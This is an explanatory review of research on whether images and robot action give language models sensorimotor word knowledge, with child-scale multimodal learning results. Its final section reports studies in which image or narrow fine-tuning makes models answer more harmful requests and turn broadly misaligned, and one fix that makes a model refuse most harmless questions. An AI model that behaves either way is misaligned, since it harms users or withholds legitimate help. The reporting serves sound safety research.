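Playing a game might teach a model more about words such as "heavy" and "grasp" even if it doesn't improve the model's reasoning. If language understanding needs a body, a model trained only on text should know little about how things look, feel and move, and adding sight and action should supply that knowledge. Researchers test this by checking how well models match people's ratings of words. Text supplies much of this knowledge. Images add only a little to a model already trained on a lot of text, and there is very little evidence that action adds anything.

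### One word, eleven ratings

Sensorimotor norms are people's ratings of how strongly they connect a word with each sense and each part of the body. According to *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026), the largest English set is the Lancaster norms, for which 3,500 people rated 39,707 words. Each word has 11 ratings from 0 to 5. Six are for sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (feelings inside the body, such as hunger). The other five are for movements of the hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, head, and torso.

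In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected the same 11 ratings for Chinese words, with at least 20 people rating each one. They also tried to predict the ratings from text. The table shows both sets of numbers for the word "breakfast".

| Sense or body part | People's rating | Predicted from text |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | 4.50 | 3.04 |
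| Smell | 3.90 | 2.31 |
| Mouth or throat | 3.80 | 2.58 |
| Sight | 3.60 | 3.26 |
| Interoception | 2.95 | 2.37 |
| Touch | 2.70 | 1.55 |
| Hand or arm | 2.65 | 1.90 |
| Head | 2.15 | 1.60 |
| Hearing | 1.50 | 1.18 |
| Torso | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| Foot or leg | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The predictions come from word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear near. Chen and colleagues used vectors that Tencent had trained on Chinese web pages and news. They fitted a regression on nine-tenths of the words and used it to predict the ratings of the rest. The regression gives each number in the vector a weight and adds up the results. The ratings of "breakfast" were not used to fit the regression that predicted them. The predictions matched the broad pattern, but they put sight ahead of taste, and the highest ratings came out too low, closer to the average.

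### Comparing a model with people

Researchers can also ask a language model directly for its ratings. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues gave models the instructions written for people, but the models kept replying that they had no body. The researchers then asked the models how much people experience each word through a given sense.

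The usual measure of agreement is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the words:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose people rank four words by smell as coffee, rose, cup and justice, while a model puts rose first and coffee second. Two words are one place out, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0.

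A model could do well on each scale separately and still arrange words differently from people. Pasta and roses both have strong smells, for example, but people consider pasta more like noodles than like roses. Representational similarity analysis tests for this by treating each word's ratings as coordinates and calculating the distance between every pair of words. It then correlates the model's distances with people's.

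### What text provides

Xu and colleagues compared four models' ratings of 4,442 words with people's ratings. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. The researchers used the Lancaster scales and seven others that aren't about a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. For each model and scale, they checked whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

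| Type of scale | Model and scale combinations | No sign that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a sense or body part | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on senses and movement. The models were also weaker on both in the similarity analysis, but the order was less regular. For OpenAI's models, the correlation with people's distances was only about 0.02 lower for the senses and 0.21 lower for movement. For Google's models, it was about 0.2 lower for both.

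Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be hard for models because people seldom describe it in writing, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. Neither reason would explain why regressions predict people's ratings so well from text alone. Across the 11 scales, Chen and colleagues' predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. Their similarity analysis gave 0.54. They used simple word vectors because a large model might have been trained on images, or even on the published norms.

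Gupta and colleagues got a similar result in English with 34,110 words and phrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from word vectors had a mean squared error between 0.015 and 0.020, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. The errors were smallest for taste and smell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Chinese result, because more than 80 percent of words in the Chinese norms score below 1 for these two senses. When most scores are low, a low guess is rarely far wrong, even if it doesn't show which words involve taste or smell more than others.

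Some sensory associations come from spelling. Gupta and colleagues generated nonsense words, used a model to predict how strongly each would be associated with different senses and body parts, and asked 281 students which words best fitted each one. The students' choices correlated with the predictions on six of the 11 scales, most strongly for interoception, at 0.73. The model gave "crilollering" the highest possible rating for hearing. Because the word is made up, that association presumably came from its resemblance to real words.

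The regressions had an advantage over Xu and colleagues' models because they learned from thousands of human ratings. They show that word use contains a lot of sensory information, but not that a language model will use it on its own.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a large difference between what models can rate and what they mention. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering the senses, movement, emotion and social life. Larger models did better, and the best reached a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, compared with about 0.89 expected between two groups of people.

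The researchers also asked each model for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensorimotor, emotional, social and purely verbal associations, and compared the proportions for each word with people's. The highest correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words.

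Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text will close this gap. But companies train chatbots to give informative answers, so their answers about "what comes to mind" may sound like dictionary entries. Testing the same models before that training would show how much of the gap is due to style.

### What images add

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of training on images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM 2. GPT-4 was a generally stronger model, so a higher score alone would be weak evidence that images had helped. They checked whether GPT-4 improved most on the scales closest to sight. In people's ratings, how easily a word brings an image to mind is closely related to sight (0.69), while torso movement is almost unrelated (0.02).

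How closely a scale relates to sight accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement across scales for OpenAI's models and 26 percent for Google's. This is consistent with an effect of images, but some of the scales far from sight had little room to improve. For example, GPT-3.5's correlation for pleasantness was already 0.90, and GPT-4's was 0.93. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images are evidently not the only way to reach that level.

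Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. The 30 models they tested included several VLMs and the text models those VLMs were built from. Of the more than 1,700 test items, 1,400 were multiple-choice questions about the senses, presented without images. For example, models had to answer whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and which way the opening of a 7 faces after the digit turns 45 degrees.

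| Text model | Score | VLM built from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The vision-language model did better in every pair, but by an average of only 2.3 points. Training on images also adds captions and practice at answering questions, so even this small gain may not come from sight. Among Alibaba's larger commercial models, the text-only Qwen-Max scored 68.7 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for Qwen-VL-Max.

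The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0 percent, while a group of graduate students scored 86. But on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude scored 91.6 percent and the students 88. Claude trailed only on the visual questions, many of which involve folding shapes or rotating symbols. These test spatial reasoning as much as knowledge of how things look. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

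Yang and colleagues' other test used 349 sensory words, each with a synonym and an opposite. A model passed the item for "dry", for example, if its vector for that word was closer to its vector for "waterless" than to its vector for "wet". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the highest overall score at 72.2 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for a version trained with images. Models often failed when opposites were spelled alike, as "sugarless" and "sugary" are. CLIP, which learns by matching captions to photographs, did best on visual words, scoring 75.4 percent, but it scored only 65.1 percent on words for the other senses.

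### Why an earlier study found a larger benefit

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, reported a much clearer gain from images. They asked which of two things was heavier, hotter or harder, so guessing would score 50 percent. They trained three small networks of similar design on the same photo captions, but only the CLIP network was also trained on the photographs.

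| Property | BERT-style, captions only | GPT-style, captions only | CLIP, captions and photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 50.7% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Temperature | 49.5% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Hardness | 50.9% | 50.0% | 62.2% |

All three networks were trained on the same text, so this comparison is better controlled than one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OPT, a text model with 175 billion parameters, averaged 55.8 percent on these properties, while a released version of CLIP with 123 million parameters averaged 69.5 percent.

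But the researchers tested the models differently. For the GPT-style models, they checked which of two sentences, such as "the water is colder than the frying oil" and its opposite, was assigned the higher probability. For CLIP, they checked which object's vector was closer to that of a phrase such as "a photo of a heavy object", and reported the results for whichever adjective worked best. One released version of CLIP scored 65.2 percent with "heavy" and 35.6 percent with "light-weight", an average of 50.4 percent, which is almost exactly chance. "Soft" and "hard" average 51.7 percent. Li and colleagues blame ambiguity, since "light-weight" also brought up lamps and pale colours, but choosing the adjective after seeing the scores still makes CLIP look better than it is.

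The rest of the disagreement probably comes from how much text the models were trained on. The networks in the 2023 comparison were trained on no text except captions, whereas Yang and colleagues' VLMs began as language models trained on vast amounts of text, which may already have taught them most of what photographs could. The questions also differ. Photographs give some evidence about which objects are hot or heavy, but they rarely show a digit being rotated. Images may therefore help most when a model has been trained on little text. Researchers can test this by training models on about as many words as a child hears.

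### Training on the ratings themselves

A model can also improve its ratings without any new sensory input. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 words, then tested it on 1,572 others. Before fine-tuning, the model's sight ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though it can process images. The table shows the results of the similarity analysis, which compares distances between words.

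| Fine-tuning data | English test | Dutch test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

What the model learned carried over from one language to the other and from the senses to movement. Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, raised its score for movement in English from 0.105 to 0.345.

The improvement carried over much less between types of task. Wu and colleagues trained another copy on 800 of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions. The copy's score for movement rose only to 0.140, and its ratings were no better than the original model's on five of the 11 scales. Training on the questions did help with similar questions, since Yang and colleagues had used them to raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58.2 to 79.3 percent.

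If training on answering questions had given the model a fuller grasp of how things feel, its ratings should have improved too. More likely, each kind of training mainly taught the model to apply what it had learned from text to one kind of task. Wu and colleagues present fine-tuning as an efficient way to narrow the "embodiment gap". Fine-tuning does bring the ratings closer to people's, but if it can do that, high agreement isn't evidence that a model has sensed anything.

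### An agent that learned words by acting

Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, asked whether an agent that learns words only in order to act will organise them as a language model does. They used BabyAI, a simple grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent sees the nearby part of the grid and can turn left or right, move forward, and pick up, drop or open objects.

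The agent learned 108 instructions, which combine six verb phrases, three objects and six colours. "Go to" and "move towards" mean the same thing, as do "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid", and the sixth verb phrase is "pick up". The part of the network that processed the instructions started with no knowledge of language and learned by copying 10,000 demonstrations from a program that always chose the correct action. This is behaviour cloning, although Milano and Nolfi describe it as learning through interaction. Ten trained copies succeeded about 85 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the task.

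The researchers then compared the agent's vectors for the 108 instructions with those of language models and VLMs. They used precision-at-k, which measures how many of an instruction's k nearest neighbours two models have in common:

P@k = (number of neighbours on both lists) ÷ k.

If the five instructions closest to "go to the red ball" in the agent include two of the five closest in a language model, P@5 is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The final score is the average over all 108 instructions.

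| k | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | BLIP | BERT | CLIP | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

At k = 15, the agent shared 66 to 70 percent of its neighbours with the four closest models. Three of these, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, are language models, and they shared 83 to 93 percent with one another. The fourth, BLIP, is a vision-language model. Training on images doesn't explain the pattern, though, because CLIP is also a vision-language model and matched the agent poorly. At k = 1, the agent and the closest models agreed on the nearest neighbour for only about five to seven of the 108 instructions.

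### Whether shared words explain the match

Every model read the same sentences, made from a small set of phrases. Twelve instructions differ from "go to the red ball" in only one phrase. Two models that only counted shared phrases, with no knowledge of balls or movement, would both put those 12 among the 15 instructions nearest to it, giving a P@15 of at least 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80. The agent scored lower than that with every language model.

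Milano and Nolfi compared their results with random vectors and with shuffled sentences. Both controls remove the effect of shared words along with any shared meaning, so neither can separate the two. Shared words don't guarantee a close match, since BERT and CLIP were given the same words and matched the agent much less well. But the researchers made the vectors for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek by averaging over all the words in a sentence, which tends to give sentences with the same words similar vectors, while for BERT they used a single summary vector. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because BLIP also produces a single vector.

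Synonyms offer a better test of meaning. The agent has to do the same thing whether the instruction says "go to the red ball" or "move towards the red ball". If the agent and a language model both placed such pairs closest together, their nearest neighbours would match for at least the 36 instructions that use one of these two phrases, giving a P@1 of 0.33 or more. The highest score was 0.07. The two therefore seem to share broad groups of instructions but very few nearest neighbours. Testing an untrained copy of the agent's language network would show how much of this similarity comes from the wording.

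### What similar geometry implies

Other researchers have found similarities between text and vision models. Milano and Nolfi describe earlier work in which a simple linear map could translate between their internal vectors. In 2024, researchers at MIT proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is a shadow of a single underlying reality. Under this hypothesis, text and images are two such shadows, and a model could infer that reality from either one.

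The BabyAI agent provides little support for this idea, because the shared wording could explain much of the result. The 21 models in *The Grounding Gap* resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so they may have converged because they learned from similar text in similar ways. A stronger test would compare a language model with an agent that had never received any words, using the agent's vectors for the objects themselves.

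If two models do arrange things similarly, developers can connect them more easily, because a simple map may be enough to pass information between them. That could help a language model control a robot, but training on action wouldn't necessarily improve the language model. If text has already produced the same arrangement, action may have little to add. There is more room for improvement where models still differ from people, as Xu and colleagues found with movement.

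Milano and Nolfi also tried to rotate or reflect the agent's vectors to fit those of the other models. The fit was poor even for the closest language models, with a mismatch of about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where unrelated vectors score about 1. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the two models' words refer to the same things, as the text with "left" and "right" swapped illustrates.

A direct test of action would compare a VLM and the robot model built from it with the Lancaster norms. Many robot models can no longer answer questions, so researchers would have to predict the ratings from the models' internal vectors, as Chen and colleagues did. They would also need a copy of the VLM trained on the same camera images without the movements. If robot training teaches a model something about words, the predictions should improve most for hand and arm ratings, and by more than they do in that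 copy.

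## Whether seeing helps a model learn words from little text

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), while current language models train on trillions. Even if large amounts of text supply most of what pictures could, pictures might still help a model trained on very little text. Researchers have tested this by training small models from scratch on amounts of language closer to a child's. Pictures help these models learn about concrete things, but the benefit is small and does not extend to grammar. In the main experiment that varied the amount of text, the benefit had disappeared by 32 million words.

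### Captions with and without pictures

Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, trained small networks on captioned photographs from the web. Their smallest training set had 4,300 captions, or 64,000 words, and their largest had 2.1 million captions, or 32 million words (about 50 million tokens). At each size they compared three kinds of training:

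- **Captions alone.** The model learned to predict each next word.
- **Captions with photographs.** The model learned from the same captions and also received the images.
- **Single words with photographs.** The researchers split each caption into separate words and used each one as a label for the image. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" gave the labels "dog" and "beach", among others, but no information about how the words fit together.

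The table compares single words with photographs against captions alone, on four tests of word knowledge.

| Test | Little text | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how related two words are | Better | No better |
| Predicting features, such as that apples are edible | Better | No better |
| Identifying relations, such as synonym or opposite | Worse | Worse |
| Identifying parts of speech | Worse | Worse |

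Combining whole captions with photographs brought almost no extra benefit. A CLIP-type model did worse on whole captions than on single words. GIT, a design that predicts each word from the image and the words before it, scored only slightly better than the model trained on captions alone. Its ratings of how related words are were also almost the same, so it had apparently learned mostly from the text. Flamingo, a third design, used the images even less.

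Photographs also helped with only certain words, and most with concrete nouns. On a test made up entirely of verbs, the models trained on single words with photographs did significantly worse than those trained on captions alone. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that still photographs contain little information about actions. Photographs did not help models recognise that "Wear your shoes" is a more likely sentence than "Eat your shoes" either.

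### Learning from one child's recordings

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, rather than on captions, which children don't learn from. The training data paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking hours.

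Their model learned to match each frame with the words spoken at that moment. For frame i, the loss is

−log(exp(sᵢᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)),

where sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity between the vectors for frame i and utterance j. Suppose a frame showing a ball has a similarity of 2 with "look at the ball", and of 1 and 0 with two utterances from other moments. The correct utterance gets 67 percent of the total, and the loss is 0.41. Raising its similarity to 3 would reduce the loss to 0.17. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames.

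In the main test, the model received a word and chose the matching frame from four taken from the child's recordings. It was right 61.6 percent of the time across 22 common objects and places, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A version trained on frames randomly matched with utterances scored 26.7 percent, so the model had learned from what the child saw and heard together. The released version of CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored only 66.7 percent on the same frames.

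The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. It scored 34.7 percent on photographs of 64 kinds of object against white backgrounds, while CLIP scored 99.4 percent. It was right more than half the time on only 16 of the 64 kinds. It also had trouble with words for things that look very different from one frame to the next, such as "hand" and "toy", and did better with "car" and "crib". It could not have learned grammar, because it averaged the vectors of the words in each utterance, which discards their order.

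This experiment shows that a simple method can link some words to objects using little data, but it doesn't show that seeing reduces the amount of text a model needs. The test requires choosing a picture, so a text-only model can't take it.

The result also holds for other children. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, transcribed about 500 hours of recordings from three children and trained separate models on each child's data. Each child's recordings were enough for a model to link words to objects, and the links partly carried over to the other children's recordings. These tests also cover mainly concrete nouns.

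Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result with a harder test. In *EgoBabyVLM*, they trained two kinds of VLM on 863 hours of head-camera video from young children. Their benchmark covers common and rare words, adjectives and simple grammar, with both realistic and cartoon pictures. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Training data | Matching model (CLIP+) | Captioning model (LLaVA) |
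|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional video | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| Captioned photographs, three-quarters mismatched | 61.2% | 50.9% |

The researchers kept the datasets to a similar size, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the differences. People talking to a child often mention things that are out of view or that the child saw a minute ago. Even when the object is in the frame, it may be surrounded by clutter. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for dealing with this. The system first picks out objects and follows them through a few seconds of video, then matches the utterance to the whole set of tracked objects instead of to a single frame.

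### Images in the BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is an annual competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in its smaller track. It has allowed images in every round.

| Year | Rules on images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Allowed, with other non-linguistic data, in the "Loose" track | Loose entries tended to score below text models trained on 10 million words |
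| 2024 | Separate track with 100 million words and unlimited images | Eight models from three teams, none better than the baselines |
| 2025 | Separate track with 100 million words | One entry, well below the baselines |
| 2026 | No separate track, but images allowed in the text tracks | A model with image-based word vectors was above the official baselines in July |

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the 2023 round, concludes that existing designs were not good at using several kinds of input together. For 2024 the organisers supplied 2.9 million images and two baseline models, built on GIT and Flamingo. The Flamingo baseline averaged 65.2 on the text tests and 54.5 on the vision tests. The best entry scored lower on both, averaging 61.3 and 52.6.

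The organisers used the same two designs as baselines in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only entry, BitMar, scored 49.0 on language tasks and 26.7 on vision tasks, while the Flamingo baseline scored 55.8 and 49.3. Researchers did beat the baselines in papers presented that year, one of which won an award.

Image training made little difference to the baselines' scores on text-only tests. The Flamingo baseline scored 0.4 points higher than the best text-only baseline with the same word budget in 2024, and 0.4 points higher than a plain GPT-2 in 2025. Better-designed text models beat it by about 10 points in 2024 and 7 in 2025. On measures such as reading times, the image-trained baselines matched people less closely than GPT-2 did, scoring 4.1 and 7.6 against its 17.1.

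These comparisons don't isolate the effect of images, because half of the words in the multimodal training data came from captions, which contain less varied language than conversations and stories. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil, 2025) reports multimodal models that beat earlier multimodal baselines but underperformed on grammar. Averaging their weights with those of a text-only model helped, much as merging restored language ability in π0.5.

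Lin, Rust and colleagues tested the text part of each model before and after training with images. With the children's recordings, the score fell from 72.4 to 71.4 for the matching model and from 58.8 to 54.6 for the captioning model. With captioned photographs, the matching model barely changed, while the captioning model fell from 65.1 to 58.1. When every caption was paired with the wrong photograph, the captioning model scored only slightly lower, at 56.1. Most of the captioning model's drop therefore seems to come from how it was trained, not from what the pictures showed.

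### Pictures before text

In 2026, the BabyLM challenge moved image-text data into its main tracks and kept a limit of ten passes through the training data. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) tested giving a model visual information only once, before it read any text. A language model's token vectors normally start as random numbers. For a word such as "banana", Bylinina took image regions that people had labelled with that word, ran them through a vision network trained without text, and used the average output as the starting vector. The model then trained on about 10 million words of ordinary text.

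The comparison is well controlled because the model with visual vectors and its text-only counterpart had the same architecture, text and training method. The visual vectors improved knowledge of object properties in all nine combinations of vocabulary size and vision network, by an average of 1.3 points. They made no consistent difference to grammar.

Bylinina also built a more specific test, where a model should prefer "A cucumber is green" to "A dune is green". The version with visual vectors was ahead after 1 million words and still 2.2 to 2.9 points ahead at the end of training, in all three repetitions. By then most vectors had moved far from their starting values, but they kept some of their original arrangement relative to one another.

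It is less clear that the model learned about particular words from the pictures of them. The model improved more on pairs of nouns that both had visual vectors than on other pairs, but those nouns were also more common. After adjustment for word frequency, the gains were almost equal, at 1.2 and 1.0 points. Many of the nouns counted as having no visual vector also shared word fragments with nouns that had one. Giving each word another word's visual vector would help show whether the content of the pictures matters.

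Bylinina tried to settle the question by generating pictures for 1,155 more words, but this did not improve the result on the cucumber test. The new pictures often showed several of the words in one scene, so those words had nearly identical vectors. Yet the extended model scored 40.62 overall on the BabyLM leaderboard on 19 July 2026, compared with 39.63 for the original visual version and 37.91 for the text-only one, and ranked fifth among entries trained on 10 million words. Since the extra pictures raised the overall score without improving knowledge of objects, small differences on the leaderboard are weak evidence about grounding.

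### Learners that act

None of these models acts, and few child-scale language studies use a learner that does. A head camera records what a child chose to look at and pick up, but a model trained on the video controls neither, like the passive kitten in Held and Hein's experiment. Vong and colleagues say that their data leave out action and embodiment. Lin, Rust and colleagues say that current models may need, among other things, a connection between language and the effects of actions.

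In BabyLM's "Interaction" track, introduced in 2025, a larger language model corrected or scored what a smaller one wrote, with no physical action involved. The winning entry scored 54.4 on language tasks, barely above the track's baseline of 54.1 and well below the best text-only baseline of 63.0.

Robotics researchers have worked for longer on learners that act, but with different aims. *Interactive Language Learning by Robots* is about the transition from babbling to the sounds of words, a stage before learning what most words mean. *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture* combines language and behaviour through supervised learning. The BabyAI agent also starts without language, but it learned only 108 instructions, and it learned them from demonstrations.

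Verbs would be the best place to look for a benefit of action, because still photographs made models worse at verbs. Researchers could train one small model on a robot's video, speech and movements, and another on the same video and speech without the movements. If the first model needed fewer words to learn the difference between "push" and "pull", the movements would have helped.

### Where the saving ends

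Pictures can reduce the amount of text a model needs to learn words, but the best evidence suggests that this advantage disappears by 32 million words of captions. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years, at a steady rate, would reach 32 million in about four years, so pictures could still matter when children are learning their first words. The language models inside robots are trained on far more text. Olmo 3's 6 trillion training tokens are 120,000 times the 50 million tokens at which the advantage had disappeared.

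The limit may be higher for ordinary speech. Captions describe what is in a picture, but people in conversation often leave out what everyone can see. A model might therefore need many more words of conversation than of captions to learn that bananas are yellow. Bylinina found a gain with text more ordinary than captions, but tested only one amount, so the result doesn't show how much text it would take for the advantage to end. Repeating Zhuang and colleagues' experiment with conversations and stories would give a better estimate.

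Visual information may also keep helping simpler models as the amount of text grows. *Language with Vision* (2022) reports that adding it improved word vectors trained on two small collections of text, as well as vectors trained on much more. But those vectors come from GloVe, an older method that learns from counts of which words occur together, and a modern language model can learn more from the same text.

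Even below the limit, some of the reduction in the text a model needs may come from human labelling rather than from the pictures themselves. Bylinina's visual vectors came from 563,000 image regions that already had labels, and Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled example is worth at least seven from natural speech.

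## Whether sensory and robot training changes safety behaviour and moral judgement

Training on images and actions may change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Researchers can look for such changes by counting how often the model refuses harmful requests, asking it to choose in moral dilemmas, or giving it a questionnaire about its values. These tests can give different results. For example, a model may refuse fewer harmful requests because it has become more compliant in general, but still make the same choices in moral dilemmas.

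There are also two ways to change a model's behaviour. Training alters its weights, while showing it an image or telling it that it controls a robot alters only its input. An experiment that compares a chatbot with a robot mixes the two. There is a fair amount of evidence on image training and very little on robot training. Some of the largest drops in refusal occur without any training, when someone asks a model to point or move instead of answering in words.

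### Refusal before and after training on images

Developers usually build a VLM by training an existing language model on images with questions and answers. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested whether this makes the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests. They gave the same text-only questions to three language models and to VLMs built from them, so any difference came from the training. One of their tests has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo.

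| Language model | VLM built from it | Unsafe questions answered | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.5% to 26.5% | 74.0% to 91.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 5.5% to 10.0% | 75.2% to 85.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | MiniGPT-v2 | 3.0% to 16.5% | 68.4% to 88.8% |

The VLMs answered more of both the dangerous and the harmless questions. Image training seems to have made them more willing to answer in general, rather than worse at telling the two apart. The researchers counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so a confused reply would also count.

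Unsafe training data were part of the cause. An automatic filter found 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's data, and retraining the 7-billion-parameter model without them lowered its rate on unsafe questions from 26.5 to 22.5 percent, still more than twice Vicuna's rate.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered both the text and the images before training and still found a large effect. Llama 2 Chat gave harmful answers to 10.4 percent of harmful written requests before image training and 54.4 percent afterwards, although its general language scores barely changed. The share of harmless questions it refused also fell, from 68.0 to 19.6 percent.

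Later models show that the loss is common but not inevitable. *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained on images, video or audio with the language models they were built on. Four of the six were less safe on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Two of these four were built on Qwen2-7B, which gave harmful answers to 15.9 percent of the requests, while they did so for 36.0 and 34.1 percent. But Qwen2-VL-7B, which the researchers trace to the same language model, gave harmful answers to only 11.4 percent. It had trained on far more data than the other two. Its developers may also have added safety training, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that from the effect of images. The other model that improved, an audio model, gave no harmful answers, compared with 8.2 percent for its language model, but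 this is hard to interpret because it was poor at following instructions of any kind.

The content of the images and answers also matters. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Its misalignment score, out of 100, was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on written questions. With a much smaller LoRA update, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so a written test alone would have missed nearly all of the damage. The two tests used different questions, though, so the images may not account for the whole gap. By contrast, *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) describes making VLMs safer by training them on questions about threat-related images.

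### Harmless text has a similar effect

The loss of refusals may have little to do with sensory data, because training on ordinary text can cause it too. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training on common, harmless text datasets weakened a model's safety, though less than training on harmful ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) confirms this in two newer language models, which became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

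A plausible explanation is that models learn to refuse late in their training, and that further training on almost anything will weaken this habit unless the new data contain refusals. Image datasets contain thousands of questions that the model is supposed to answer and hardly any examples of declining, so training on them would teach it to answer.

Lee and colleagues didn't train a second copy of Llama 2 Chat on the same questions and answers with a written description in place of each picture, so their results don't show whether images do additional harm. They did find that the damage depends on which layers training changes. When they froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to recognising harmful requests, the model lost less of its safety on written tests. Freezing the upper layers did not help as much, even though those layers had changed more.

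Adding refusals to the training helps, but it has a price. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of doing it:

- **Mixing examples of refusal into the image training.** Harmful answers to requests with images fell from 96.2 to 3.1 percent, but harmful answers to written requests fell only from 54.4 to 44.8 percent.
- **Training on refusals afterwards.** Both rates fell to 0.7 percent, but the model then refused 73.2 percent of harmless questions and got worse at understanding images.
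- **Averaging weights.** A mixture of 40 percent of the cautious model's weights and 60 percent of a more capable model's kept most of the safety of the first and most of the visual ability of the second.

### Robot training and harmful purposes

Comparing a robot model with the VLM it came from is much harder. Many VLAs output only movements, so they have no way to refuse, and testing them for refusals would show little about how training changed them.

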